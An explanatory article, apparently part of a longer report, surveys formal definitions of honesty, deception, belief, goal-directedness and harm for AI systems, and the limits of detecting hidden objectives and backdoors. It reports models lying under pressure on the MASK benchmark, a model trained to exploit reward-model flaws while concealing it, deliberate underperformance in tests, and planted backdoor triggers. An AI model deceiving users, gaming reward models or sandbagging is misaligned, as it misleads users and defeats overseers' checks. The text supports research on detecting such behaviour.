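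If a team labels a fixed set of prompts once, its claim concerns agreement with those labels. If every dangerous prompt in the set is also rude, a variable for rudeness will pass every swap. Adding polite but dangerous prompts rules out that mistake, but the dangerous prompts may still all mention chemicals or all be longer than the harmless ones. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that researchers can separate two concepts only if they observe one changing without the other. They treat naming a feature as a separate claim that needs its own evidence, and warn that people tend to project human concepts onto structure that may not match any of them.

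Automatic labeling doesn't remove the problem. A language model can describe a feature, and researchers can score the description by how well it predicts when the feature is active, but Joshi and colleagues point out that such scores can be high even for random structure. They also note that if changing some activations makes a model refuse harmful requests, that supports a claim about the tested prompts. It doesn't show that those activations are the model's refusal mechanism, or that the change will still work against a new jailbreak (a prompt written to get around the model's training).

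"The user is lying" is harder still. Two people can type the same sentence, one truthfully and the other not, and a network that receives only the text will have the same activations for both, so no variable inside it can track whether the user is lying. At best, a variable could track whether the text reads like a lie, and people would have to define what that means.

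## Honesty, deception and the problem of defining belief

A network's answer alone can't show whether the network is being honest, just as a text alone can't show whether its writer is lying. A definition of honesty for a network has to specify what would make it true that the network believes one thing and not another. Researchers have proposed several exact definitions of honesty and deception, which treat belief in quite different ways.

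### Saying what is true and saying what one believes

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, call an answer truthful if it is true, and honest if it reports what the speaker thinks is most likely. In their example, a football referee rules on offside from the reports of linesmen who are right 99 percent of the time. If the linesmen wrongly report an offside and the referee repeats it, he is honest but not truthful. Another referee has linesmen who are always right, but he suspects them of taking bribes and overrules a correct report. He is also honest but not truthful, even though he had all the information he needed.

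A liar can also tell the truth by accident, as in Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall* (1939). In the version used in *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* (Icard, Bourgne and colleagues, 2026), Falangists in the Spanish Civil War interrogate Pablo about where his comrade Ramon is hiding. Pablo thinks Ramon is at his family's house, so he tells them Ramon is in the cemetery. Ramon happens to be there, and the Falangists find and kill him. Pablo's answer was truthful but not honest, because he believed it was false.

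Icard and colleagues formalize the difference between honesty and truth with two lists of facts, one for the speaker's beliefs and one for the world. A statement is honest if the speaker's list supports it, and true if the world's list does. Pablo's answer is an "erroneous lie", and the misinformed referee's ruling is an "erroneous truth". A logic program classifies each statement and applies several moral theories to it. A Kantian rule against dishonesty forbids both the lie about the cemetery and an earlier lie that Ramon was in Madrid. A rule that nobody owes the truth to a murderer permits both. A rule that counts only actual results permits the Madrid lie but forbids the cemetery lie, because it led to Ramon's death.

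The researchers wrote Pablo's list of beliefs by hand, so the program does not have to work out what he believes. It treats anything missing from the list as something he believes is false. If he had no idea where Ramon was and named a place at random, the program would also class his answer as dishonest. Icard and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot represent a speaker who believes neither a statement nor its opposite, and that it leaves out the intention to deceive.

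### Deception in a structural causal game

Ward and colleagues defined deception, including the intention behind it, in terms of a structural causal game. This is a causal model in which several agents make decisions and each has a utility function. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate the definition. An agent $S$ deceives an agent $T$ about a statement $\varphi$ if:

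- $S$ intentionally causes $T$'s decision,
- $T$ has a false belief about $\varphi$, and
- $S$ does not believe $\varphi$.

Their main example is a war game. $S$ is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only $S$ can observe which. $S$ defends or retreats, and $T$ then decides whether to attack. $T$ earns 1 for attacking a weak $S$ or leaving a strong one alone. $S$ earns 2 if $T$ doesn't attack, plus 1 if it defends when strong or retreats when weak. In equilibrium, $S$ always defends and $T$ attacks only if $S$ retreats. A weak $S$ earns 2 by defending, but would earn only 1 by retreating, because $T$ would attack.

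An agent intends an outcome if that outcome is its reason for choosing its policy over some alternative. To test this, suppose the outcome would happen under the alternative too, and ask whether the agent would switch. The alternative here is the honest policy, in which a weak $S$ retreats. If $T$ were certain not to attack, a weak $S$ would earn 3 by retreating and 2 by defending, so it would switch to retreating. It therefore defends in order to prevent an attack.

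The definition of belief also relies on behavior. An agent believes $\varphi$ if it acts as though it had observed that $\varphi$ is true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that $\varphi$ is false. When a weak $S$ defends, $T$ does not attack, just as $T$ would not attack if it had seen that $S$ was strong. If $T$ had seen that $S$ was weak, $T$ would have attacked. $T$ therefore falsely believes that $S$ is strong.

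The weak $S$ would defend whatever its type, so its action doesn't depend on what it observes. If beliefs are inferred from actions, it therefore believes neither that it is strong nor that it is weak, although it has observed its own weakness. This approach can't identify a belief that doesn't affect the action in question, and an agent hiding a belief often acts as it would without that belief.

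If a game is fully described, a computer can check all three clauses. Sahbane and colleagues wrote a program that checks them for every possible starting state. They used it as a shield during training, so that an agent could adopt a better policy only if the policy passed the check. They compared the shield with a method that stops an agent from learning to influence the other agent at all. Both methods produced the honest policy in the war game. In a second game, $S$ could usually earn points only by helping $T$ guess a number, but one time in ten it could earn more by misleading $T$. The shield found the best honest policy in this game, but the other method learned nothing. The shield must start from a policy already known to be safe, and checking every state would become impractical in a larger game.

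### Hard cases for the definition

This definition correctly counts misleading true statements as deception. Suppose a seller knows that a car's previous owner crashed it, and tells a buyer, "I've never had an accident in it." The buyer concludes that the car is undamaged and pays the full price. The seller would have been willing to mention the crash if the buyer were certain to pay anyway. All three clauses of the definition hold, although the seller's statement was true. A definition that only compares a speaker's words with the speaker's beliefs would classify the remark as honest.

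The definition also counts bluffing as deception, since the weak $S$ is bluffing. A poker player who bets heavily on a bad hand to make an opponent fold is therefore deceiving, which fits the ordinary meaning of the word. But poker players consent to bluffing, so a rule against all deception would forbid fair play. People can exempt poker once and for all, but a negotiator who says "I can't go above 300" is harder to classify, because the other side may or may not expect such claims to be true.

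The definition works less well for uncertain agents because it treats belief as all or nothing. Someone who reads a calibrated forecast of a 10 percent chance of rain and leaves their umbrella at home acts as though they had seen that the day would be dry. They would have taken the umbrella if they had seen that it would rain. By the definition, they believe the day will be dry, although they would say there is a 10 percent chance of rain.

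$T$ is in the same position. $S$ always defends, so its defense gives $T$ no evidence about its strength, and $T$ should put the chance that $S$ is strong at 90 percent both before and after it. When $S$ turns out to be weak, $T$ has lost a sensible bet. $S$ has concealed its weakness, but it is doubtful that $S$ gave $T$ a false belief. The clauses require $S$ to cause $T$'s decision, but not $T$'s belief.

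A system without stable beliefs can also satisfy the clauses. For example, a chatbot might call a mushroom edible or poisonous depending on how the user phrases the question. If it calls a poisonous mushroom edible to please the user, it may count as deceiving, because the last clause requires only that it not believe what it conveys. That seems fair for a careless human adviser, but it is less clear for a chatbot, because someone must first establish that it was trying to please the user.

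### Eliciting latent knowledge

In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu asked how developers could train an AI to report what it knows, whatever form that knowledge takes inside it. They called the problem eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. In their thought experiment, an AI guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through cameras. A thief might take the diamond and fake the camera image, and the AI might know this when the people watching do not. If people reward the AI for answers that seem right to them, it may learn to report what it knows, or it may learn to predict what a person watching the cameras would conclude. As long as the cameras are reliable, both kinds of AI give the same answers.

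Christiano and his co-authors stated the problem informally. Friedl and colleagues turn it into mathematics with a causal model $M^*$ of the real environment and another, $M^A$, that represents the agent's beliefs. A question asks for the value of a variable $Y$ that the developers cannot observe, such as whether the sun shone on a day for which they have only temperature, rain and wind records. If the agent observes $o$, its answer $y$ is honest when

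$$\Pr_{M^A}(Y=y\mid o)\ \ge\ \Pr_{M^A}(Y=\hat y\mid o)\quad\text{for every value }\hat y$$

An answer is truthful when $Y=y$ in reality. The developers can base their feedback only on variables they observe. An agent is robustly capable if it finds the best policy under every possible change to the probabilities in its environment, which is far more than any existing system can do.

**When honesty and truthfulness coincide.** If the agent's observations always determine the true value of $Y$, and the agent is close enough to robustly capable, its honest answers are exactly the true ones. The proof uses an earlier theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt that a nearly optimal agent's beliefs must closely match the real environment. Given the agent's observations, the true answer has probability 1 in the real environment, so an agent whose beliefs match closely enough gives it a probability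 above one half, and its best guess is right. The referee with fallible linesmen fails the observation condition, and the suspicious referee fails the capability condition. The theorem covers almost all environments in which the best answer depends on the state of the world and the answer affects nothing else that the score depends on, so it does not cover an assistant whose score depends on how users react to its advice.

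**When the evaluator makes learnable mistakes.** Suppose a developer rewards an AI for agreeing with an engineer about whether code is correct, and the engineer misses 70 percent of a certain kind of bug. An agent that is sure such a bug is present earns the reward 70 percent of the time if it calls the code correct and 30 percent of the time if it tells the truth. Friedl and colleagues prove that, under the same conditions on the environment, every robustly capable agent is then dishonest. It gives the answer it expects the evaluator to give. If the engineer missed only 30 percent of these bugs, the honest answer would earn the reward more often, so occasional errors don't have this effect.

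Suppose the engineer who evaluates an agent's reports on whether code is correct judges all the training code correctly but would misjudge some harder code. An agent that reports whether the code is correct and one that reports what the engineer would say earn the same reward throughout training. If the training strategy does not distinguish between agents that perform optimally in training, it may produce the second agent, which will be dishonest about the harder code that the engineer would misjudge.

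The last theorem is narrower than the claim in the paper's abstract that no training based only on behavior and feedback can produce an honest agent with certainty. A strategy counts as indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may produce either one. Under that definition, the conclusion follows almost immediately once the two goals earn equal rewards. The useful part is that a perfect record of correct answers can't remove the ambiguity.

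The theorem does not establish how likely training is to produce a dishonest agent. Real training methods favor some networks over others, perhaps simpler ones, and they might favor honest reporting. The theorem would not apply to a training strategy that reliably did so, or to an evaluator that never made mistakes, but nobody has shown that either exists.

Friedl and colleagues suggest as future work that developers could also base their feedback on the network's internals. This would require a reliable way to read beliefs from the activations, and several incompatible readings can fit the same network. The model also assumes that the agent and the developers divide the world into the same variables. If nothing in the agent's model corresponds to "the diamond", it is unclear what an honest answer about it would be.

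### Measuring belief by asking without pressure

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when it is not being pressured to lie. Each of the 1,500 examples starts from a factual statement whose truth is known, such as one about the US poverty rate in 2020. Each also has a pressure prompt, written by a person, that gives the model a reason to state something false, for instance in a press statement or a grant proposal.

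The researchers then ask the model about the same fact neutrally, three times. If the question has a yes-or-no answer, they also ask two related questions. If all the answers agree, they treat the shared answer as the model's belief $B$, and otherwise they record that it has no belief. Another language model extracts the claim $S$ that the model made under pressure. They count the claim as a lie if $S \neq B$. The usual definition of lying also requires an intention that someone accept the statement as true. The researchers tried to elicit this intention with realistic prompts, but they did not check for it.

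Among ten leading models, the share of examples on which a model lied ranged from 26.6 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0 percent for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but less honest ($-0.60$). Two checks support the labels. People who labeled each step by hand reached the same final verdict on 86.4 percent of 150 sampled examples. When the researchers removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o about its earlier statements, its replies agreed with the labels in 83.6 percent of cases.

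Newer models score much better. Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard uses the 500 unpublished examples, and its honesty score is the percentage of examples without a lie. Claude Sonnet 4 with extended reasoning scores 95.3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet without it scores 72.3, and OpenAI's o3-mini at high reasoning effort scores 46.8. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's own tests, reports 95.4 percent for Claude Mythos Preview, 90.3 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 89.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Differences of a few points mean little because the automatic labels disagreed with human ones in about one case in seven.

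*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that changing Llama-3.3-70B's activations as it wrote raised its score from 53.6 to as much as 81.2 percent. The model was evidently able to answer honestly in many cases where it had not.

Companies also use the benchmark to make decisions. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) measures deception by how often the model lies on the benchmark. According to the critical forum post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, the company had set a limit of 50 percent and then released a coding model that lied on 71.9 percent of examples. xAI justified the release by saying that few people would use that model as a general assistant.

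The scoring rule is weak for such uses because it counts evasive answers and missing beliefs, which make up about 25 to 35 percent of responses, as "not lying". A system that tossed a coin for every yes-or-no answer would score about 97 percent on these questions, higher than Claude Sonnet 4's overall score. It would give the same answer three times in a row a quarter of the time, and would then match on both related questions a quarter of the time. It would therefore appear to have a belief in one case in 16, and would contradict that belief half the time.

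The benchmark also does not measure deception like the seller's. In a forum discussion of *The MASK Benchmark*, its makers explained that they mark lies of omission as evasion and leave measuring them to future work. Many prompts also ask for text aimed at a third party, so a model may "lie" as a speechwriter does, without misleading the person it is working for.

A high MASK score doesn't seem to predict much about deception elsewhere, though the evidence is thin. *Lies We Can See* (2026) compared 12 models' MASK scores with how often they won a social game as the impostor, and found no statistically significant relationship. Twelve models is a small sample, and winning the game measures skill at deceiving, whereas MASK measures willingness to state falsehoods.

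### Which fact makes it a belief

The definitions agree about the mistaken referee, but they disagree about the other speakers.

| Speaker | Deception in a causal game | Match with a list of beliefs | Best guess | MASK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Referee with mistaken linesmen | Not deceptive | Honest | Honest | Honest |
| Pablo, who names the cemetery | Not deceptive, as the Falangists' belief is true | Dishonest | Dishonest | Lie |
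| Seller who hides the crash | Deceptive | Honest | Not an answer to the question | Evasive |
| Speaker with no settled belief | Can be deceptive | Dishonest | Always has a best guess | No lie |

Some of the disagreement is harmless, because honesty and deception are different concepts and people can reasonably want separate rules against stating falsehoods and against misleading. The disagreement in the last row is more serious. Applying any of these definitions to a network requires deciding whether it has a belief at all. Depending on the definition, that is determined by what the network would do if it observed something else, what it answers when it isn't under pressure, or what its internal model of the world contains.

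Philosophers have a similar disagreement about people. Dispositionalists hold that believing something means being disposed to act in certain ways, while representationalists hold that it means having a certain internal representation. The choice rarely matters for people, because someone who sincerely says the ice is thin usually also avoids walking on it. Friedl and colleagues note that no theory of belief is universally accepted, and represent beliefs as a causal model without choosing between the theories.

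The facts that might determine what a trained network believes can easily conflict. Suppose a company trains a model to call a drug safe in every conversation, with or without pressure. MASK would record the belief "safe" and class the model as honest. Now suppose the same model also manages a hospital's orders and avoids the drug whenever an alternative is available, but would order it after observing proof of its safety. The behavioral definition then implies that in this role the model believes the drug is dangerous. A researcher might also find a variable inside the network that tracks bad trial results and drives the orders, but would again need separate evidence that it means "dangerous".

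A developer could choose any one of these definitions, and honesty would then have an exact condition. But the company's model would be honest under one definition and dishonest under another. Collecting more of its answers wouldn't settle whether it is honest, because the definitions disagree about which of its answers and actions express what it believes.

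## Defining agency and goals in order to rule out hidden objectives

A model that calls a drug safe but avoids ordering it may have a goal that it does not disclose. Developers would like to prove that a system has no hidden objective, meaning a goal it pursues without their knowledge. To state this property exactly, they need a definition of pursuing a goal. Most attempts start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that people are justified in treating something as an agent with beliefs and desires when doing so helps them predict its behavior.

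### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn Dennett's view into a calculation. A device description maps inputs directly to outputs, as in "if there is a wall ahead, turn right". An agent description names a goal and predicts that the system will usually take the best action for reaching it. Let $M_d$ be the probability that the device descriptions, averaged together, give to the observed behavior, and let $M_g$ be the same for the agent descriptions. If both kinds are equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives:

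$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{behavior})=\frac{M_g}{M_g+M_d}$$

A falling stone is a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, since describing it as a device takes about as long as describing it by its goal. The network that chose moves for the Go program AlphaGo only reacts to the current board, but it is better described as an agent, because "it wants to win" is much shorter than a huge table of weights.

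The researchers tested the method on a shape moving through a grid with four colored balloons. The device descriptions were tables that gave a response for each combination of the last move and the kind of square ahead. The agent descriptions allowed only four goals, one per balloon. When the shape went straight to a balloon, the odds favored "agent" by about 940 to 1. When it simply turned at every wall, the method favored "device".

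In another run, the shape headed for one balloon and then turned toward a different one. The agent descriptions fitted much better than the device descriptions if they allowed a change of goal, but worse if they didn't, so the result depended on which descriptions the researchers had included. The method classified a shape that moved at random as a device with 92 percent probability, although neither kind of description fitted it well, because the method assumes that one of them must be right.

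### Changing the consequences

A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is perfectly suited to reducing the flow of water, but it is not trying to. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue in *Discovering Agents* that a definition based only on what a system actually does may class such a rock as an agent. They also point out that a system that makes only one choice between two options behaves too simply for a goal to shorten its description. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects.

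In their example, a mouse stands on the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The ice makes it slip to the opposite side a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability $0.75\times0.9+0.25\times0.1=0.7$. If researchers change the ice so that the mouse slips three quarters of the time, and let it learn this over repeated trials, going left gets the cheese with probability 0.7 instead. If the mouse then switches to going left, it is an agent. The rock is not an agent, because it would stay as it is if someone widened the pipe.

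If someone rewired a heater to cool the room, the existing thermostat would not adapt, though its designers would have built it differently had they known. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat is an agent only when considered together with its design process. Similarly, they class the training of a network as an agent, but generally not the finished network, whose weights no longer change. This is a problem for anyone looking for a hidden objective in a finished network. However, a language model can sometimes adapt without any change to its weights by reading about a change in its prompt, and it would then pass the test for agency.

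The result also depends on which variables the model contains. One common training method uses a critic, which predicts how much reward each action will bring, and an actor, which chooses actions using those predictions. An engineer who models only the critic as an agent would wrongly conclude that the system isn't trying to influence its surroundings, but modeling the actor and critic as a single agent shows that it is. A separate problem is that the method for identifying agents merges two agents into one if they have exactly the same utility function.

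### Scoring a single choice

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) object that Kenton and colleagues never define which variables count as the changeable workings of the world. The same causal model can be drawn with or without those variables, and Kenton and colleagues' method finds an agent in only one version. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues replace this yes-or-no test with a score, maximum-entropy goal-directedness (MEG). A system scores highly for a goal if assuming that it pursues the goal predicts its actions much better than random guessing.

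Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right, with equal probability, and moves to one side. For each success rate that a mouse could achieve, the researchers take the policy that achieves it and is otherwise as random as possible. Here that policy moves toward the cheese with a fixed probability, whichever side the cheese is on. They then choose the success rate whose policy best predicts the real mouse, and compare its predictions with a coin's. In general, for a policy $\pi$ and a utility function $U$:

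$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\pi^{*}}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{D}\big(\ln \pi^{*}(D)-\ln\tfrac{1}{n_D}\big)\Big]$$

The sum covers each decision $D$, $n_D$ is the number of options in that decision, and $\pi^{*}$ ranges over the as-random-as-possible policies. If the mouse moves toward the cheese with probability $p$, the formula reduces to:

$$p\ln p+(1-p)\ln(1-p)+\ln 2$$

For $p=0.9$ this is $-0.095-0.230+0.693$, or about 0.37 nats, where a nat is a unit of information based on natural logarithms. The last column of the table multiplies the score by $-1$ when the policy does worse than chance.

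| Mouse's policy | MEG for getting the cheese | With a sign |
|---|---|---|
| Always toward the cheese | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Toward it 90 percent of the time | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Toward it 80 percent of the time | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| A coin toss | 0 | 0 |
| Always to the left, wherever the cheese is | 0 | 0 |
| Toward it 10 percent of the time | 0.37 | −0.37 |
| Never toward it | 0.69 | −0.69 |

Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) measures how unlikely it is that a policy's performance is an accident. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a mouse that always avoids the cheese gets the maximum score. They defend this result because the mouse must know where the cheese is to avoid it every time. This is useful for finding a model that deliberately fails a test, since it needs much the same knowledge as one that passes.

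The unsigned score would be a bad basis for a rule against a harmful goal, because a guard who always prevents a leak and a thief who always causes one get the same score for the goal of causing a leak. The paper suggests a signed version as a remedy but uses the unsigned one for simplicity.

MEG also stays the same when every utility is doubled, and it is zero for any outcome the system can't affect. Its maximum grows with the number of decisions, from 0.69 for one two-way choice to 6.9 for ten such choices, so a threshold that suits a short task won't suit a long one.

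### Why behavior fits many goals

Developers looking for a hidden objective don't know which utility function to test. MacDermott and colleagues therefore also define MEG for a class of utility functions, as the highest score of any function in the class. But the utility function with the highest score may not represent the system's real goal.

Any deterministic policy is optimal for some utility function, such as one that awards a point whenever the system takes the action the policy chooses. By this standard, a rock has the goal of lying still. MacDermott and colleagues avoid the problem by defining goals over outcomes and excluding the system's own actions. A language model's actions are the words it writes, so they advise against measuring its goal-directedness toward its own text. One could also penalize complicated utility functions, but would then have to choose the penalty.

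Several goals can fit the same behavior, even if the goals concern only outcomes. In one experiment, an agent crosses a 4-by-10 grid to a strip of goal squares while avoiding a cliff. When the strip was four squares long, the optimal policy scored 18.9 for its actual reward, but a computer search found other goals that scored 35.4 on average over several runs. The policy always went to the nearest goal squares, so "reach the nearest squares" predicted its moves better than "reach any of the four". A policy that moved at random 10 percent of the time scored 2.4 for its actual reward and an average of 26.1 for the best goals the search found.

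Some goals differ only in situations that haven't come up. If all the cheese so far has been yellow, "get the cheese" and "get the yellow thing" each score 0.69. Tests that change the mouse's surroundings can separate them, for example by offering it white cheese and a yellow sponge. But no test so far separates "get the cheese" from "get the cheese until nobody is watching, then escape". Friedl and colleagues' result about reporters that behave identically in training relies on the same kind of ambiguity.

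### Whether goals are in the eye of the beholder

Some philosophers conclude that there is no objective fact to measure. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue against both behavioral tests such as MEG and attempts to find goals inside a network. Their argument has roughly these premises:

1. The behavioral approach justifies attributing a goal to a system by how well the attribution predicts its behavior.
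2. To make such a prediction, someone must first choose a formal model, including what counts as the agent and how finely to describe its goal. For instance, a mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry.
3. Several such models can predict the same system well, each in its own context, and none of them is the uniquely correct one.
4. The network's internals don't settle the matter either. Different mechanisms can serve the same goal, and a goal may depend partly on the outside world. A mouse might be looking for cheese while its brain represents only something yellow.

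They conclude that a goal-directedness score describes how well a model fits a system, and not a property of the system alone.

The second premise is hard to dispute, because the balloon and grid experiments each gave different answers under different models. The third is less secure, because two models that have predicted equally well so far may disagree about what the system would do in a new situation, and researchers can often create that situation. The third premise does hold for situations that nobody can create or think of.

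The evidence for the fourth premise is weak. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple classification tasks, then trained other classifiers to identify a network's task from its raw weights. These classifiers did no better than chance. But sorting points into two groups is hardly a goal in the relevant sense, and raw weights are hard to interpret. Other researchers might succeed by examining the activations, or by changing them and observing the effect.

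The best reply is that the score is relative but still precise. *The Veto Variable*, a 2026 preprint, argues that measuring goal-directedness against stated candidate objectives makes the interpretation explicit. Speed is also relative, since a passenger can be still relative to a train and fast relative to the ground, but each figure is exact. If a developer lists the goals, outcomes and situations in advance, MEG has a definite value for each policy, and nobody has to interpret each new case. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using such measures as practical tools, with stated assumptions and in appropriate settings.

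The comparison with speed is imperfect because physics has a formula for converting speeds between reference frames, but no one has an equivalent for goals. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that agency itself also depends on the frame, since someone must decide, for example, where an agent ends and its environment begins. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this makes agency a property of the observer's perspective. The choice of frame matters for a safety rule because a proof about a listed set of goals doesn't cover goals that nobody listed.

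### "No hidden objective" as a formula

With a class of goals $G$, a set of possible inputs $X$ and a policy $\pi$, the property is easy to write:

$$\forall g\in G,\ \forall x\in X:\ \neg\,\text{Pursues}(\pi,g,x)$$

"Pursues" could mean that the signed MEG score for the goal $g$, in situations like $x$, is above a threshold. This definition meets the test for a formal specification, because people choose $G$, $X$, the threshold and the meaning of "situations like $x$" only once. But checking every $g$ in $G$ and every $x$ in $X$ takes a lot of computation.

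If the set of goals $G$ contains all utility functions, including those over the system's own actions, every deterministic policy violates the formula, so no useful system can satisfy it. If $G$ is a short list, such as copying its own weights or disabling a monitor, a developer can check each item, but the system could still have a goal that is not on the list.

A list may also forbid useful work. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can influence its target only through certain intermediate outcomes, it scores at least as highly for those outcomes as for the target. An agent that can prepare tax returns only by obtaining financial records will therefore score at least as highly for obtaining the records as for preparing the returns. A rule against obtaining sensitive records would need exceptions, some of which may depend on the circumstances.

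A neural network that can represent many utility functions removes the need to list candidate goals. However, the search for the best-fitting goal can stop too early, so it gives only a lower bound on the score. In the grid experiment with a single goal square, the search averaged 34.3 over several runs, although the actual reward scored 37.8. A lower bound can reveal a goal, but proving that there is none requires an upper bound.

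A definition that rules out hidden objectives must cover every input, because a system may pursue a goal only after a rare signal. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has $10^{5000}$ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. If the signal appears in one prompt in a million, a test of 100,000 random prompts has less than a 10 percent chance of including it. An attacker who picks the signal can make it much rarer.

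Averaging also hides such behavior. Suppose a mouse moves at random on 99 percent of days, but a bell rings on the other 1 percent and it always goes to the cheese. Its overall success rate is 50.5 percent and its MEG score for the cheese is about 0.00005, but its score on the days with a bell is 0.69. To detect this, someone has to know that the bell matters and score those days separately. A verifier would not need to know the signal, but no verifier can yet handle a large language model, and "pursues" is harder to verify than a condition that outputs stay within a range.

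### Limits on detecting planted behavior

Backdoors are a simpler version of the same problem. A backdoor is a planted behavior that appears only on certain inputs. For example, a network might read a stop sign as a speed limit sign when the stop sign has a particular sticker. Cryptographers have proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can detect some backdoors.

A statistical result doesn't need those assumptions. In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) imagine that a coin toss decides whether an attacker replaces some of a network's training examples. A detector receives the trained network and some clean examples and must determine whether the training data was altered. A detector that guesses at random is wrong half the time. The researchers ask whether one detector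 can do better than that against every attacker and every kind of clean data.

A detector for planted training examples can fail even when it has the training examples themselves and knows the exact probability of every clean example, but not what the attacker planted. If the number of possible examples is infinite, then for any such detector there is some combination of clean data and attack on which it does no better than a coin toss. This holds even if clean and planted examples must be very different from each other, with an overlap of at most $\beta$. A detector that has only the trained network has less information, so it cannot do better.

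For a finite number $K$ of possible examples, a detector with an error rate of at most $\alpha$ needs a training set of at least this size:

$$N\ \ge\ \frac{\ln 2\alpha}{2}+\sqrt{\frac{(\ln 2\alpha)^2}{4}+(\beta K-1)\ln\frac{1}{2\alpha}}$$

For 28-by-28-pixel grayscale images, $K$ is about $10^{1888}$. With a 1 percent overlap and an allowed error rate of 10 percent, the training set would need more than $10^{940}$ images, whereas MNIST has 60,000. Pichler and colleagues find that universal detection is feasible only for very small tables of data.

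The theorem covers the worst case. A detector that knows what the attacker would plant can do very well, and existing methods find particular kinds of backdoor. Pichler and colleagues conclude that every successful method must make assumptions about the attacker, stated or not. They also complain that researchers test almost all defenses only on networks with backdoors, and so don't report how often the defenses raise false alarms on clean ones.

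A hidden objective might be easier to find than a backdoor, because a model that pursues a goal across many situations leaves more evidence than one that misreads a single sign. It might also be harder to find, because it could arise in training without any attacker, and then nobody knows what to look for. The theorem assumes that someone has tampered with the data, so it doesn't cover that case.

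### Auditing instead of proving

People can also look for a hidden objective without defining one in advance. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to have one. Its objective was to get high scores from reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during training, by exploiting their known flaws. The model usually did not admit this when asked. Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the objective. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts, did not.

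This is a good result for human judgment, but four teams are a small sample. The organizers also knew the answer and could tell each team whether it was right. In a real audit nobody has the answer, so a team that finds nothing can't tell whether the model has no hidden objective or has one that they missed. The teams also knew there was something to look for, which probably made them more persistent.

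Later exercises had less success. Later in 2025, Anthropic tested automated auditors, built from its own models, on the same model. A single auditor identified the hidden objective in 13 percent of attempts, and a system that combined findings from many parallel investigations did so in 42 percent. The UK's AI Security Institute ran a different contest that year, in which one team trained some of five models to underperform deliberately in tests, and the opposing team could not reliably tell which.

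In each exercise, people had to decide what would count as a hidden objective or as deliberate underperformance, and whether the evidence was strong enough. They could consider goals that nobody had listed, whereas a proof of the formula above covers only listed goals. But a successful audit shows only that one goal is present, and an audit that finds nothing is weak evidence that there are none.

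## Harm and manipulation

Almost any developer would want to rule out the goals of "causing harm" and "manipulating the user". Lawmakers rely on the same words. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) notes that the European Union's proposal for its AI Act contained over 25 references to "harm" or "harmful". Philosophers have tried to define harm for decades, and one concluded that people should drop the concept.

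### Harm as a comparison with a default

The obvious definition is that an action harms you if you would have been better off without it. Beckers and colleagues replace it with one built from a causal model, a utility between 0 and 1 for each outcome, and a default utility $d$. An action $x$ that leads to the outcome $o$ harms a person if

$$u(o)<d$$

and if there is an alternative action $x'$ and a better outcome $o'$ such that doing $x$ instead of $x'$ caused $o$ instead of $o'$.

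To check the causal part, one replaces $x$ with $x'$ in the model and sees whether $o'$ follows, possibly while holding other variables at their actual values. The harm is strict if the alternative would have been at least as good with nothing held fixed, meaning that $u(o)\le u(o'')$, where $o''$ is the outcome of $x'$ in that case.

### A cannonball, a tip and an operation

Suppose Batman dies of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so the heart attack did him no harm under the obvious definition, which requires that he would have been better off without it. In the causal model, Batman dies if his heart stops or if the cannonball kills him, and the cannonball can kill him only if his heart is still beating. The variable "killed by the cannonball" can be held at its actual value, false. He then lives if the heart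 attack is removed, so the heart attack caused his death, and if the default is being alive, it harmed him. The harm is also strict, because he would have been no worse off without the heart attack. Beckers and colleagues give a similar example in which a military drone bombs a refugee camp that rebels were about to destroy.

Whether a failure to help counts as harm depends on the default. If Batman thinks of giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them, Robin is worse off than he would have been with the clubs, yet few people would say that Batman harmed him. With "no clubs" as the default, Robin's outcome is no worse than the default, so there is no harm. The case of a diner who leaves no tip has the same causal model and even the same utilities. The diner harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips and the natural default is a tip, but not in much of Europe,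 where the default is no tip.

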